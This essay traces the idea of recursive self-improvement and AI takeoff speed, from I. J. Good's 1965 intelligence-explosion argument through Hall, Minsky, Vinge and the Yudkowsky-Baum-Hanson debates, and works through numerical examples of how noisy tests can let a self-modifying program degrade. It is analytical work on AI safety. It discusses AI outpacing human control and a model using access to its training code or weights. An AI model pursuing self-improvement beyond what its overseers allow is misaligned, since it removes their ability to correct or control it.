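# Recursive self-improvement and the takeoff question in early AI safety discussion

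## Good's argument and the question it left open

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an AI system improves itself or designs a successor, and the improved system is better at making the next improvement. The idea is about as old as AI research. The proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, usually considered the start of the field, listed self-improvement among seven topics for study (J. Storrs Hall, *Self-improving AI*, 2007).

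Recursive self-improvement attracts interest because it is a feedback loop. A machine that is good at designing machines might produce a better designer, which might produce a better one again. If the loop ran fast enough, machines could surpass human ability before anyone had time to respond. The British statistician I. J. Good expected this rapid rise and called it an "intelligence explosion". Other writers have thought that the loop would run slowly or stall after a few rounds.

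"Takeoff" usually means the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it. A takeoff is "hard" or "fast" if it takes hours to months, and "soft" or "slow" if it takes years or decades. These terms describe only the takeoff's speed, not its cause. A hard takeoff could come from one very good idea by human researchers, and recursive self-improvement could proceed slowly for decades, so showing that AI will improve itself does not show that it will do so quickly. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, coined the term "seed AI" for a program that starts below human level and whose makers design it to understand, rewrite and improve its own design.

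### The argument of 1965

Good had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs. He presented his argument in talks in 1962 and 1963 and published it in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Most of that long paper concerns memory, meaning and the brain. The argument itself takes up one paragraph, which comes apart into five steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one able to "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".
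2. Designing machines is one of these intellectual activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and human intelligence would fall far behind.
5. So the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

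Step 1 is a definition and step 2 is hard to dispute. The rest is inference, apart from the proviso, which is sometimes omitted when the paragraph is quoted. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013), for example, ends its quotation with a full stop just before the proviso. Good was unsure what the machine would be worth. His paper opens by stating that human survival depends on building one early. A few pages later he puts its value at a "megakeynes", a million times the value to the world of the economist J. M. Keynes, but says it is uncertain whether that value is positive or negative.

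Good was responding to B. V. Bowden, who had said on British television in August 1962 that building a machine as intelligent as a man was pointless, since it is easier to make human brains the usual way. Good agreed that a machine with only ordinary attainments would be a waste of money, but he thought it "fairly probable" that anyone who could build one could achieve ultraintelligence at double the cost. This is the closest he comes in the paper to saying how far ultraintelligence is from human level, and he offers no calculation. His guess also covers only what human engineers would spend on a first machine, not how much more intelligence another doubling of the money would produce or how much a machine would gain by redesigning itself.

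Good had been bolder in an earlier essay, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962). He argued there that the main difficulty was building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Evolution took billions of years to produce a human baby but spent only about a million of them on human forms, so he supposed that the last stage was short. Going from lizard to baby would multiply the cost many times, but going from baby to baby Newton "and better" would add only a small percentage. People would then educate the machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. Science would then undergo an "explosive" development, far faster than any before, with giant strides every month in fields such as medicine. He guessed that the date would be 1978.

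In the 1962 essay, Good also raised a doubt that he left out of the 1965 argument. He wrote that machines might turn out to have a ceiling and be "merely fantastically useful" for work that needs a huge memory and little intelligence, though he thought it "odds on" that no such ceiling exists. An editor of the volume added in brackets at the end that some problems, such as those in psychical research, might be so hard that even a very good artificial intelligence would need a very long time to make progress on them. The same idea appears in many later arguments for a slow takeoff.

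Good assumed the machine would be a very large artificial neural network that learned through positive and negative reinforcement, much as a child does, rather than a program whose intelligence was written by hand. The network would have millions of units working in parallel, perhaps connected by tiny radio transmitters, and would be able to use an ordinary computer and a large information store. It would need to be very good at ordinary language so that its instructor could teach it quickly and it could later teach the instructor. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build such a machine in the twentieth century, but nobody did. His guess about the method was much more accurate than his guess about the date, since the leading AI systems of the 2020s are large neural networks that work in ordinary language and learn partly by reinforcement.

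That guess about method fits a little awkwardly with the argument, because a network that learns like a child does not know how it works, any more than a child knows neurology. In 1962 Good described people teaching the machine its own construction as a separate step. In 1965 he relied instead on his definition, by which a machine that surpasses everyone at every intellectual activity also surpasses them at AI design, and he did not explain how it would acquire that skill.

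Good also answered an objection from a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it does not want to lose its job. He did not think this was a great obstacle, because such a machine could still add new equipment to itself, bit by bit, until nobody would recognise it. He therefore considered both machines that build successors and machines that alter themselves. Until ultraintelligence arrived, he expected the best intellectual work to come from close partnerships between people and machines, and he thought these partnerships might be impressive enough to attract large grants by about 1980. On this view, people would take part in the improvement loop well before any machine could run it alone.

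### Where the inference has a gap

Good's argument gives no figure for how much better the next machine would be than the one he defined, how soon it would arrive, or how many rounds of improvement would follow.

Suppose the first machine scores 100 on an invented scale of ability and designs a successor that scores 110. If each later gain is half the one before, the next machines score 115, 117.5 and 118.75. Every machine designs a better one, but none ever reaches 120. Now suppose every gain is 10 points, but the first design takes one year and each later design takes twice as long as the one before. Ten rounds then take 1,023 years. In both cases, step 3 of the argument holds but step 4 fails. Something like Good's explosion does follow if gains grow or design times shrink, but his argument doesn't establish which of these cases would occur.

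Even step 3 needs an extra assumption. The machine by definition outdoes any one person, but it could be a better engineer than any living human and still be less capable than the laboratory, suppliers and published research that together produced it. Running many copies of the machine, or running it faster, may well solve this, but that depends on cost and on how well the copies cooperate, and Good did not state this assumption.

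Hall made a related point. If human intelligence can eventually create an artificial mind equal to a human one, that mind could create another at the same level, but it does not follow that either could keep improving without limit. Hall took the word "universality" from the theory of computation, where a universal computer can imitate any other, and used it for a hypothetical level of capability at which a program can improve itself without limit. He then asked whether any mind could have this property and whether human minds do. Both questions would remain open even if human-level AI were shown to be possible.

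He found respectable evidence against unbounded self-improvement. Chimpanzees learn, but no chimpanzee will ever build a chimp-level AI. People learn a lot in childhood and then level off, and nobody has observed a human being in runaway self-improvement. For half a century, learning programs had stopped improving so regularly that many AI researchers dismissed the hope of unbounded self-improvement as the "bootstrap fallacy". Another argument concerns inductive bias, the built-in assumptions that let a learner generalise from few examples. A stronger bias makes learning faster but narrows the range of things the learner can learn.

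Hall offered the scientific community as a counterexample to all this. Individual scientists are limited by memory, lifespan and habit, but science as a whole does not seem to be, because when one person's assumptions are wrong for a problem, someone else's may be right. If people can build a machine with human-level intelligence, they can build a community of such machines. Hall concluded that universality is possible and that science is an example of it, while the average individual may fall just short. The weakness in this argument is that science has grown partly by taking in ever more people and money, so its record of progress does not show how much a community gains from its own discoveries alone.

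Hall's conclusion supports Good's view that self-improvement could continue, but counts against his view of how fast it would start. Hall argued that unlimited feedback could begin only once human-level AIs had reached the level of research scientists and there was a community of them. He therefore expected a slower takeoff than others did. He also expected the first human-level AIs to be "secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers", because automatic programming was then among the least developed parts of AI. Programming came early instead, which removes one of his reasons for expecting a slow takeoff. The need for a community remains, but software is easy to copy, so one might form soon after the first AI research scientist appears.

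Philosophers later tried to close the gap with an explicit premise. David Chalmers, in *The Singularity* (2010), credits the basic argument to Good. In a follow-up that Yudkowsky quotes, Chalmers called the key issue the "proportionality thesis", which holds that among systems of a certain class, an increase in intelligence brings an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems they can design. If this is true, the series that never reaches 120 cannot occur, since gains do not shrink from round to round. The thousand-year series can still occur, because the thesis does not specify how long each round takes. The thesis is also open to challenge. David Thorstad, in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022), argues that a rapid explosion depends on scientifically implausible assumptions about growth.

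Yudkowsky defends the intelligence explosion, but he does not treat it as unquestionable either. He poses the open quantitative question of whether a system that uses its improved intelligence to improve itself further can get sustained returns.

### Minsky, Vinge and the other early writers

A small number of people carried the subject from Good to the online debates of the 2000s.

- 1966: Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research at MIT, takes up self-improving programs at the end of his article for *Scientific American*'s *Information* issue.
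- 1985: Ray Solomonoff, who worked on the theory of machine learning, publishes *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, with a small mathematical model in which progress runs to infinity at a finite date.
- 1993: Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and a science fiction writer, presents *The Coming Technological Singularity* at a NASA symposium.
- Late 1990s: Yudkowsky begins to write about self-improving AI, and the economist Robin Hanson models an economy in which machines do skilled work.
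- Around 2000: Yudkowsky starts the SL4 mailing list, where enthusiasts discuss seed AI and its dangers.
- 2008: Hanson and Yudkowsky debate the speed of takeoff at length on a shared blog.

Minsky said people most often asked whether programs could learn from experience and so improve themselves, and whether this was the obvious path to intelligence. He answered "both yes and no" to each question. Programs of the day reused methods that had worked before and tuned some of their own settings, but none could make an important change in its own basic structure. For that, Minsky wrote, a program would need a rudimentary understanding of how it solves problems and some ability to recognise an improvement. He saw no reason in principle why a machine could not have both, though existing programs could improve only programs much simpler than themselves.

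This gives Good's loop a threshold. Human programmers make all the important changes until the machine reaches it. Then, in Minsky's words, "a rapid evolutionary process will begin", in which the machine improves both itself and its model of itself, so each round leaves it better informed for the next. Minsky gave no figure for "rapid" and thought it hard to say how near the threshold was. With more confidence, he wrote that it was unreasonable to think machines could become nearly as intelligent as people and then go no further. That is a fair argument against a ceiling at human level, but it has no bearing on pace, since machines could pass that level slowly.

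Vinge said much more about speed. He called the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence "the Singularity" and wrote that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He argued that progress would be much faster once such intelligence drove it, and would probably include the creation of still more intelligent entities "on a still-shorter time scale". He expected the runaway to be faster than any previous technical revolution. It might surprise even the researchers who set it off, who would think they were only adjusting some parameters. He said he had only analogies for what the world would look like "a month or two (or a day or two)" afterwards.

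Vinge's main analogy is with evolution. Animals adapt to new problems at about the speed of natural selection, while people can try out possibilities in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that ran the same kind of simulation at much higher speed would gain a comparable lead over people. The analogy makes fast thinking plausible, but it is less helpful for judging how quickly a machine could use that thinking to build a better machine. Vinge also warned against relying on speed alone. He called a human-like mind on fast hardware only "weak superhumanity", and he doubted that a dog's mind, run fast enough to live a thousand years, would arrive at any human insight.

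He also described how the Singularity might fail to happen. If single neurons do far more computing than most people assumed, the hardware of the early 1990s could have been ten orders of magnitude short of a brain's computing power. Hardware progress would then begin to level off in the early 2000s, because people could not automate the increasingly complicated work of designing chips. The world would have very powerful computers, but nothing would "wake up" and there would be no runaway. The obstacle in this scenario is automating design, which Good took for granted in his definition.

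### An intelligence explosion is not an economic boom

People have often confused Good's claim with the looser one that technological progress in general is speeding up. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled discussing the looser idea with John von Neumann in the 1950s, in a conversation about ever faster technical change that seemed to approach "some essential singularity" in human history. Vinge cites this remark but notes that von Neumann was apparently still thinking of normal progress, whereas Vinge considered superhuman intellect the essence of the singularity.

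In a post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), Yudkowsky divided ideas about the singularity into three schools. The first holds that technology advances along smooth accelerating curves, so forecasters can predict when inventions will arrive. The second, which he linked to Vinge, holds that nobody can predict what happens after smarter-than-human minds appear. The third, the intelligence explosion, holds that each improvement in intelligence leads, on average, to more than one further improvement of similar size. The three schools support one another in their mild forms but conflict in their strong forms. For example, a forecaster who extends today's curve of computer performance to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, assumes that smarter designers would not change the curve.

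Hanson's 1998 paper "Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence" shows how large an economic boom can be without an intelligence explosion, and Yudkowsky uses it as his contrast case. Hanson supposed that engineers could scan human brains and run them as software, so that anyone could add skilled workers by buying more computers. In his model, the economy eventually doubles in a matter of months, even though no worker is smarter than an existing human or invents a smarter mind.

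Hall makes a similar point on a smaller scale with arithmetic about speed. If a human-level AI never improved itself but computers kept getting cheaper at the rate of Moore's law, then after ten years the same software on equally expensive hardware would run 1,000 times as fast as a person. It could read a book in a second and write a well-researched one in two or three hours. The world would change a great deal without any recursive self-improvement in the program. Conversely, an AI could improve itself many times within one laboratory before economic statistics showed any change. Growth figures are therefore indirect evidence about Good's intelligence explosion, and people disagree about how much weight to give them.

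### The questions inside the takeoff question

"How fast would takeoff be?" breaks up into several questions, and the answers can vary independently.

- What must a program be able to do before it can change its own basic structure, and how does this differ from the learning that ordinary programs do?
- How can the program, or anyone watching it, tell an improvement from a setback?
- How much new ability does each round return, and do the returns grow, hold steady or shrink?
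- How long does a round take? A system with excellent returns could still have a slow takeoff if each redesign meant a new chip factory.
- Which parts of the loop can AI take over? Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* separates improvements in software, in chip technology and in chip production. Its authors expect AI to take over the software work first, where the delay is the time needed to train a new model, and chip production last, where the delay is the time needed to build a factory.
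- Does one project pull far ahead, or does the whole world speed up together?

Yudkowsky advised treating separately the question of whether anyone would step in to slow the process. He wanted to avoid a circular argument in which an intelligence explosion is no concern because some monitoring regime would prevent it, and a failure of the monitoring regime is no concern because an intelligence explosion is impossible. He proposed asking first how fast a system could improve if it were trying to, with no obstacles beyond those already in the world.

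## Programs that rewrite their own code, and how that differs from ordinary learning

A program can rewrite its own code without getting better at anything. Some computer viruses do it only to hide from detection software. In *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, Yampolskiy (2015) distinguishes such self-modification from ordinary self-improvement, in which a program tunes itself to its task but keeps the same basic method. Only a recursively self-improving program can replace the method, and it can do so more than once. Programs that tuned themselves were common when he wrote, but he knew of no working program that improved itself recursively.

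The difference from ordinary learning is harder to define, because learning can also improve the ability to learn. A child who learns to read can then learn from books. Yudkowsky (2002) tried to define the difference in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, which appeared in a book five years later.

### The improver and the content

Yudkowsky divides a self-improving process into an improver, which makes the changes, and a content base, where the changes accumulate. In weak self-improvement, an outside improver of roughly constant intelligence works on a content base whose parts help one another grow. His examples include evolution working on the genes of human ancestors and human brains working on a stock of cultural knowledge. Knowledge makes it easier to gain more knowledge, but the brains doing the work stay about the same. In strong self-improvement, gains in the content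 base also make the improver more intelligent. A seed AI would improve itself in this way.

In his account of how this would work inside a mind, computational subsystems, such as the machinery that stores memories, give rise to general talents, which combine with acquired expertise to produce skill in particular fields. Ordinary learning uses skill to gain more expertise, but a seed AI could also use its skill to improve its own talents and subsystems. A person who studies memory research may pick up better study habits, but can't rewrite how the brain stores memories. An AI that programmed well enough could write itself a better storage routine and use it in all its later work, including further programming.

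Some people object that an intelligence can't modify itself because that would be circular. Yudkowsky replies that they are treating intelligence as indivisible. He argues that a high-level intelligence is very different from the subsystems it runs on, so it can work on them as it would on any other engineering problem.

Once an AI has improved one of its components, it is partly the cause of that component. If the AI later gets smarter, whether through its own work or its programmers', it can go back and improve the component again. Yudkowsky cautions that this second improvement need not lead to a third, and that if the AI has rewritten only a few small parts of itself, the extra gains will be small compared with what the programmers contribute.

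Yudkowsky didn't present seed AI as an easy way to build a mind, because the method gives no benefit until the AI already has some intelligence to apply. He expected a young AI to work on small parts of itself, using simple performance measures that its programmers supplied. At the lowest stage, it could only speed up code without changing what the code does. At the next, it would understand what code is for. For example, it would see what two differently built versions of a stack (a list from which a program always removes the newest item) have in common. He thought this was beyond the AI of 2002, but today's language models do it easily. Later, the AI could invent and test new algorithms. Finally, it could work from a general idea of intelligence down to its own source code and add something new that made it smarter. He warned that an AI able to invent algorithms wouldn't necessarily invent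 better ones than its programmers already had.

Yudkowsky also used the weak/strong distinction to warn against predicting a seed AI's progress from that of human culture. Culture was developed by human brains, which were already powerful and stayed constant, whereas a seed AI would start with a very weak improver that gets stronger. He concluded that the record of human culture sets neither a minimum speed for a seed AI's early progress nor a maximum for its later progress.

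### What access to code and hardware would add

Yudkowsky lists about a dozen advantages that a mind built as software might have over a human one. The most relevant here concern access to its own workings. People can think about their thoughts but not about their individual neurons, and they can't observe how they form memories or allocate attention. A software mind could have much better tools for inspecting and changing such processes. It could also have a built-in sense for code, comparable to human vision. He compares human programmers to blind painters who work one pixel at a time. He thought an AI with a sense for code might beat people at programming before it matched their general intelligence. Language models did become strong programmers while still weak at many other things, but they learned to program from huge amounts of text and code, without any purpose-built sense.

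An AI could also gain a lot from better hardware. Yudkowsky cites an estimate that the prefrontal cortex grew sixfold, relative to that of other primates, in the 5 million years leading to modern humans. Computing power that doubles every 18 months grows sixfold in 3.9 years, and a well-funded project could buy more machines. Neurons also fire at most about 200 times a second, while a chip performs billions of sequential steps in that time, so an AI might do simple, routine thinking far faster than people.

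Yampolskiy doesn't count buying hardware as recursive self-improvement. Almost any program runs better with more memory or a faster processor, but this doesn't make it better at improving itself. To qualify, he says, the system would have to engineer a faster type of memory rather than buy more of the existing type. This is a sensible rule for classifying systems, but extra hardware can still help a system improve itself. An AI that already improves itself slowly could use the new machines to search for changes it previously had no time to find.

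### Baum's challenge

In July 2006 Eric Baum, who wrote *What Is Thought?*, told the SL4 mailing list that he saw no real distinction between weak and strong self-improvement. Yudkowsky (2006) quotes Baum's message at length and replies to it in *Re: strong and weakly self improving processes*.

Baum began by suggesting that the top level of a mind may know very little. His example was a "Hayek system", a program in which an auctioneer compares bids from lower modules and picks the highest. The auctioneer is fixed code that has no information about what the modules are computing. Baum thought people could build an equally powerful mind by leaving the top level alone and adding better modules underneath. If he was right, a fixed improver is no great handicap, and it matters less that human brains have stayed the same.

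Baum then argued that the human improver hasn't really stayed the same. Language let people pass on not only facts but also ways of thinking, such as the axiomatic method, which later generations improved. He suggested that people had even developed part of their "theory of mind", the ability to work out what others are thinking, through bedtime stories and fiction. He saw these as changes to thought itself, not just additions to knowledge. He added that evolution has also become better at evolving.

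Yudkowsky's answer about the top level is convincing. An AI can use all of its intelligence to improve itself, and it matters little which layer makes the changes or which layer is changed. A mind that kept its simple auctioneer but gained better and better modules, each helping to design the next, would still be improving itself in the strong sense. Baum had described one possible design for a seed AI.

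Yudkowsky's answer about culture is less complete. He accepted that much of human mental "software" may well be cultural, but he thought most of the power lay in the brain's built-in algorithms, which he called firmware. Kanzi, a bonobo taught to communicate with symbols, picked up parts of human culture but could not have gone to college. Telling a person to try to falsify their theories may teach them something important about thinking, but carving the same words on a rock has no effect. Yudkowsky compared such instructions to levers on a very complex machine that people did not build.

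He also made what he called a "cheap shot" about hardware, which was that people can't make their neurons run a million times faster, or give themselves a hundred times as much brain, just by thinking. Evolution designed both the hardware and the firmware, so he saw no reason why equally large improvements to the firmware shouldn't be possible. He summed up strong self-improvement by saying that the further down you reach, the more power you get.

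These examples show that culture needs a human brain to work on, but not that culture leaves the improver unchanged. Baum was right that Yudkowsky's definition doesn't settle what counts as part of the improver. If only the bare brain counts, the axiomatic method belongs to the content. If everything a person has learned counts too, the axiomatic method makes the improver better, and human culture includes some strong self-improvement by Yudkowsky's own definition.

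In February 2002 the AI researcher Ben Goertzel described a brain whose low-level learning rules are fixed but whose high-level learning methods can change through learning. He contrasted it with a brain that could add new neurotransmitters, and with one that could rebuild itself at the molecular level. Yudkowsky (2002), in *Re: Seed AI milestones*, classed the first brain as weakly self-improving and the other two as strongly self-improving. So he already accepted that people can learn to learn better, but he reserved strong self-improvement for systems that can change the underlying machinery of learning, which people can't do.

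On this reading, a program that rewrites its own code does differ from one that learns in the ordinary way, because it changes itself at a deeper level. But deeper changes do not always bring more power. A faster chip may only speed up a bad method, while a new high-level idea can make a hard problem easy. Access to the lower levels also helps only if the AI knows what to change there, just as a surgeon with access to every neuron in a patient's brain would not know how to make the patient smarter.

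### Loops that did not run away

An optimising compiler translates a program into instructions that a machine can run, and makes the program faster in the process. If the compiler is written in the language it compiles, programmers can run it on itself to get a faster compiler. But a compiler has to preserve what a program does, so the faster version makes the same optimisations as the old one, and running it on itself again adds little or nothing. Yampolskiy gives illustrative gains of 20% on the first pass and 3% on the second, after which the gains soon fall to zero.

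In the 2008 debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky considered a compiler that normally runs out of time before it has tried every optimisation it knows. If it becomes 20% faster, it can try more of them and find a little extra speed. Suppose each gain is a fifth of the one before. The total speed-up is then 20%, 24%, 24.8% and so on, never passing 25%. This compiler has a small amount of strong self-improvement, because each gain makes it slightly better at finding the next one, but it stalls almost at once. A process can therefore count as strong self-improvement without going far.

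Self-improvement has gone much further in human culture than in any compiler, but each generation has to learn that culture again. A good method of thinking can spread through a population, but each person needs years of schooling to use it well because nobody can copy a trained mind into a newborn. A commenter in the 2008 debate pointed out that people can copy knowledge from one another but not the underlying ability to think, and that AIs might be able to copy both. If so, one improved AI could quickly be copied thousands of times, even if the improvement came from ordinary learning.

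Douglas Engelbart, an American computer pioneer, tried to build a loop of this kind. His report *Augmenting Human Intellect* (Engelbart, 1962) proposed using computers to make people better at intellectual work. Its research plan included a "basic regenerative feature", in which the researchers would use the tools they developed. Engelbart called this "bootstrapping". It suits projects whose results help the team do its own work. A team that builds tools for sharing knowledge can use them to build the next set, but improving cattle ranching doesn't make a team better at research.

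Engelbart's group at the Stanford Research Institute went on to build much of what he had described. *Friendly Teams* (Hanson, 2008) credits it with pioneering graphical interfaces and networked computers, and with introducing the world to the mouse, videoconferencing and email in 1968. Engelbart understood earlier than almost anyone that computer tools could improve one another, and he had a skilled team working on that. Hanson used the group as a test case, asking why its work hadn't set off a burst of improvement that carried the team far ahead of everyone else.

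Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's tools helped with too little of the work. Cutting and pasting text is much easier on a computer than on a typewriter, but most of the work of writing is finding good sentences and arguments, and the computer didn't help with that. If Engelbart overestimated by a factor of ten how much of the work went into dealing with the typewriter, an expected gain of 20% would be only 2%. His team also depended on technology from elsewhere. If the team produced 1% of the progress that it used, a 50% gain in its productivity would add only 0.5% to its overall rate of progress.

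The same arithmetic applies to any tool that speeds up only part of the work. If typing takes a tenth of the time, doubling typing speed cuts the total by 5%, and instant typing would cut it by only 10%.

Yudkowsky had loosely suggested that computers made office workers only 10% more productive. Hanson doubted that the gain was so small, especially for people making better computer tools. Another commenter thought that Engelbart's plan had more or less succeeded, since nobody could lay out the billions of transistors on a new chip without the previous generation of chips. This is a good objection to treating Engelbart's loop as a failure, because the loop did run, though it ran across the whole computer industry over several decades, and people still did most of the creative work.

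It is more informative to ask how much of the improver's work each improvement helps with than to label a case of self-improvement "weak" or "strong." A compiler only makes itself faster, and Engelbart's tools helped with the parts of research done on a screen. A seed AI would differ from both if its changes improved the thinking that produces new designs.

### Code and learned ability

Yudkowsky's picture of an AI that rewrites its own source code reflects a programmer's idea of a mind. In the comments on the 2008 debate, one reader objected that a working AI would probably consist of a fairly small program, which people would already have optimised well, and a vast number of learned values and connections. Most of the AI's ability would lie in the learned part. The AI could improve the program only a little, and it might be nearly helpless at reorganising the learned part, much as neuroscientists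 understand a single neuron far better than a whole brain. The reader also expected the network's complexity to grow faster than the AI's understanding of it.

People write the programs that train today's leading neural networks, such as large language models, but a model's abilities lie in its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Nobody wrote those numbers, and nobody can read them as a programmer reads code. Being made of software doesn't by itself give a model the clear view of its own workings that Yudkowsky hoped for.

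The prediction that people would already have optimised the small program well has proved less accurate. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, dates from 2017, nine years after the comment. Improving a short program can therefore still bring large gains, even when most of the ability is in the weights. The commenter also conceded that an AI might design a better successor even if it couldn't rework itself, which is enough for Good's argument.

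Yudkowsky partly anticipated the difficulty. When another reader described the human brain as a mass of interconnected systems that nobody could upgrade piece by piece, he replied that engineers can build software in replaceable parts. But he granted that a badly written AI might start out as a similar mess, without enough insight to make changes better than random ones, and would then gain much less from self-improvement. Today's networks are closer to that mess than to the modular program he preferred, but they have still improved quickly because training can improve a network that nobody understands.

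### What a neural network can change today

For a present-day model, "its own code" could mean any of four things.

| Part | What it is | How a model can change it | When the change takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training code | The program that sets the network's structure and adjusts its weights | It can edit this like any other code | After a new training run |
| Training data | The examples, tasks and feedback from which the network learns | It can write examples, set tasks and grade answers | After further training |
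| Weights | The numbers that training produces | Only through training, for any general gain in ability | When the new weights replace the old ones |
| Surrounding software | The model's instructions, memory and tools, and the program that runs it | It can rewrite these directly | The next time the software runs |

The table describes what models can do when they have access. A model's developer decides whether it can start a training run or access the files that hold its weights, and a large run takes far more computing power than writing the code for it.

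A model's weights are the hardest part of it to change deliberately. A model with access to the file that stores them could overwrite any number in it, but neither the model nor its makers can identify which numbers to change to make it generally smarter. Researchers can find and alter some specific facts and tendencies in a network, but they are still far from being able to redesign one by hand.

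The software around the model is the easiest part to change, and changing it raises Baum's question again. Suppose an agent writes itself better instructions, keeps notes on its mistakes and builds new tools while its weights stay fixed. In Yudkowsky's terms, it is pulling the levers better without changing the machine. But if the new tools also make the agent better at building tools, its improvements feed back into its ability to improve, as Baum said of culture. The fixed weights still limit how well it can use what it builds.

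Training data further blurs the distinction between rewriting code and ordinary learning. A neural network largely uses the same weights to store what it has learned and to process new information. A model could write training examples that make its successor better at writing examples, and the successor could do the same for the next model. Each model would be better at improving the next, even though the source code stayed the same. Ordinary learning in neural networks can therefore be strong self-improvement, so whether a system rewrites its source code is a poor test of it.

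Yampolskiy noticed a related problem with the word "self". If most of a program's code changes from one generation to the next, it is unclear what has stayed the same, so he suggested speaking of an AI that tries to create a different and better system with the same goals. A model that helps to train its successor fits this description. Yampolskiy called the process "indirect" when human scientists do part of the work, and he didn't think it was really self-improvement, because the scientists don't get smarter. That reason carries less weight as the models, which do improve, take over more of the design work.

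A model that learns only from its own output is also limited to what it already knows. In *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2026) study language models that judge their own answers. The model produces many answers to a question, about 32 in one example, and picks the best. Further training can then make it more likely to give a good answer at the first attempt. Huang and colleagues call this "sharpening". It works because a model can often recognise a good answer that it would rarely give straight away. Sharpening uses computing power to bring out what the model already knows, but to learn anything new, the model needs information from outside itself, such as the result of running a program or an experiment.

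## How a self-modifying program tells an improvement from a setback

Outside information of this kind also allows a self-modifying program to tell a good change from a bad one. Most self-improving programs use some version of this loop:

1. The program proposes a change to itself or to one of its parts.
2. It scores the old and new versions against a reference point, which is anything that stays fixed while the program judges the change.
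3. It keeps the new version if that one scores better, and otherwise reverts to the old one.

The less thought goes into each proposed change, the more the self-improvement loop depends on its scoring. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) treated natural evolution as the extreme case, since mutations are blind and improvement depends entirely on selection. An AI could choose how to divide its effort between design and testing. If it had 1,000 units of computing power and each test used 10, it could use 990 units to design a single change, or 90 to design each of ten changes. The ten hastier proposals would be useful only if the test could identify the good ones.

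A program can use four kinds of reference point, and each can fail.

| Reference point | What a new version must do | How this can fail |
|---|---|---|
| An earlier version | Beat the old version directly | The program can go round in a circle or get slightly worse at every step |
| A fixed set of tests | Pass more of the tests | Luck can decide the result, and the tests may miss important abilities or become too easy |
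| A fixed goal with a proof | Come with a proof that it serves the goal better | The program may find no proof, or may prove something from false assumptions |
| An outside judge | Win the approval of a person or another AI | The judge may be slow, biased or easy to fool |

### Gains in one area, losses in another

A program with a single job is fairly easy to judge. If a new sorting routine gives the same output in half the time, it is better. Yampolskiy points out that it is hard to claim a new version of a general-purpose AI is an improvement, because a gain in one area may come with a loss in another. He suggests measuring intelligence with IQ tests adapted for machines. That would give a single number, but whoever wrote the test would still have to decide how much each ability counts.

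The problem is worse if each version only has to beat the one before it. Suppose a program's versions have these scores, and one version beats another if it does better in at least two of the three areas.

| Version | Code | Maths | Writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 50 | 40 |
| B | 50 | 40 | 60 |
| C | 40 | 60 | 50 |

Version A of a program might beat version B on code and maths, while B beats version C on code and writing, and C beats A on maths and writing. A program that starts as A could then switch to C, then to B, then back to A. Each switch would improve its performance on two of the three tasks, but after three switches it would be back where it began.

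The program can also end up worse than it started. Suppose each switch lowers the score in every area by a further point. The program goes from A to C, now scoring 39, 59 and 49, then to B, scoring 48, 38 and 58, and then back to A, scoring 57, 47 and 37. Each version still beats the one before it in two areas, but the last is 3 points worse than the original in every area.

A fixed average would have prevented this, because the average falls from 50 to 47 over the three switches. But an average needs weights, and these depend on what the user wants. For someone who only wanted help with maths, the first switch was an improvement. The program could also keep the original version and compare each new version with the original as well as with its immediate predecessor.

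### What noisy tests do to the loop

Luck affects the score even when a program measures only one ability. Suppose the program passes about 50% of tasks of some kind. One in ten proposed changes raises this true pass rate by 2 percentage points, and the other nine lower it by 2. The program tests the old and new versions on separate random sets of 100 tasks and keeps the new version if it passes more.

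With 100 tasks, each score has a standard error of about 5 points, so the difference between two scores has a standard error of about 7, far larger than the 2-point change the program needs to detect. A good change scores higher in the comparison about 58% of the time, and a bad one about 36% of the time. Out of 1,000 proposals, the program keeps about 58 of the 100 good ones and 326 of the 900 bad ones. Only about 15% of the changes it keeps are real gains, and the average kept change lowers performance by about 1.4 points.

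The program keeps a change only when the new version scores higher, so its own records would look excellent, with an average apparent gain of more than 5 points per kept change.

With 5,000 tasks per version, the standard error of the difference falls to about 1 point. The program now keeps about 98 of the 100 good changes and 20 of the 900 bad ones. About 83% of the changes it keeps are real gains, and the average change it keeps adds about 1.3 points.

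With 100 tasks, every ten proposals lower the program's score by about 5 points on average, so running the loop faster only makes the program deteriorate faster. With 5,000 tasks, ten proposals raise the score by about 1.5 points, but each proposal needs 50 times as much testing. If 100 tasks take an hour, 5,000 take about two days on the same machines.

Smaller gains also need more testing. The number of tasks needed grows with the square of the precision, so detecting a 1-point gain as reliably as a 2-point gain takes four times as many tasks. A self-improving program that has used up its large improvements may therefore slow down even if it still finds small ones just as often. But a 20-point gain is easy to detect with 100 tasks, so noise does little to slow a takeoff that depends on a few big ideas.

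If half of the proposals were good instead of a tenth, about 62% of the kept changes would be real gains even with 100 tasks, and the program would improve. A program that gets better at proposing changes therefore needs less testing.

If both versions attempt the same tasks, neither gets an easier set by luck. Suppose that after a good change the program newly passes 4% of the tasks and newly fails 2%, while a bad change does the reverse. With 100 shared tasks, about 35% of the kept changes are real gains, compared with 15% when the tasks were separate. With 1,000 shared tasks, the figure is about 96%, which is higher than with 5,000 separate tasks.

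The drawback is that the program may become tailored to those tasks. After hundreds of rounds, it will have kept many changes that help only on the test. In *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) reduce this risk in their self-improving system by splitting the tasks into three sets. The system can study results from the first set when it proposes edits, and it uses the second to choose between versions. The researchers keep the third for measuring the final result.

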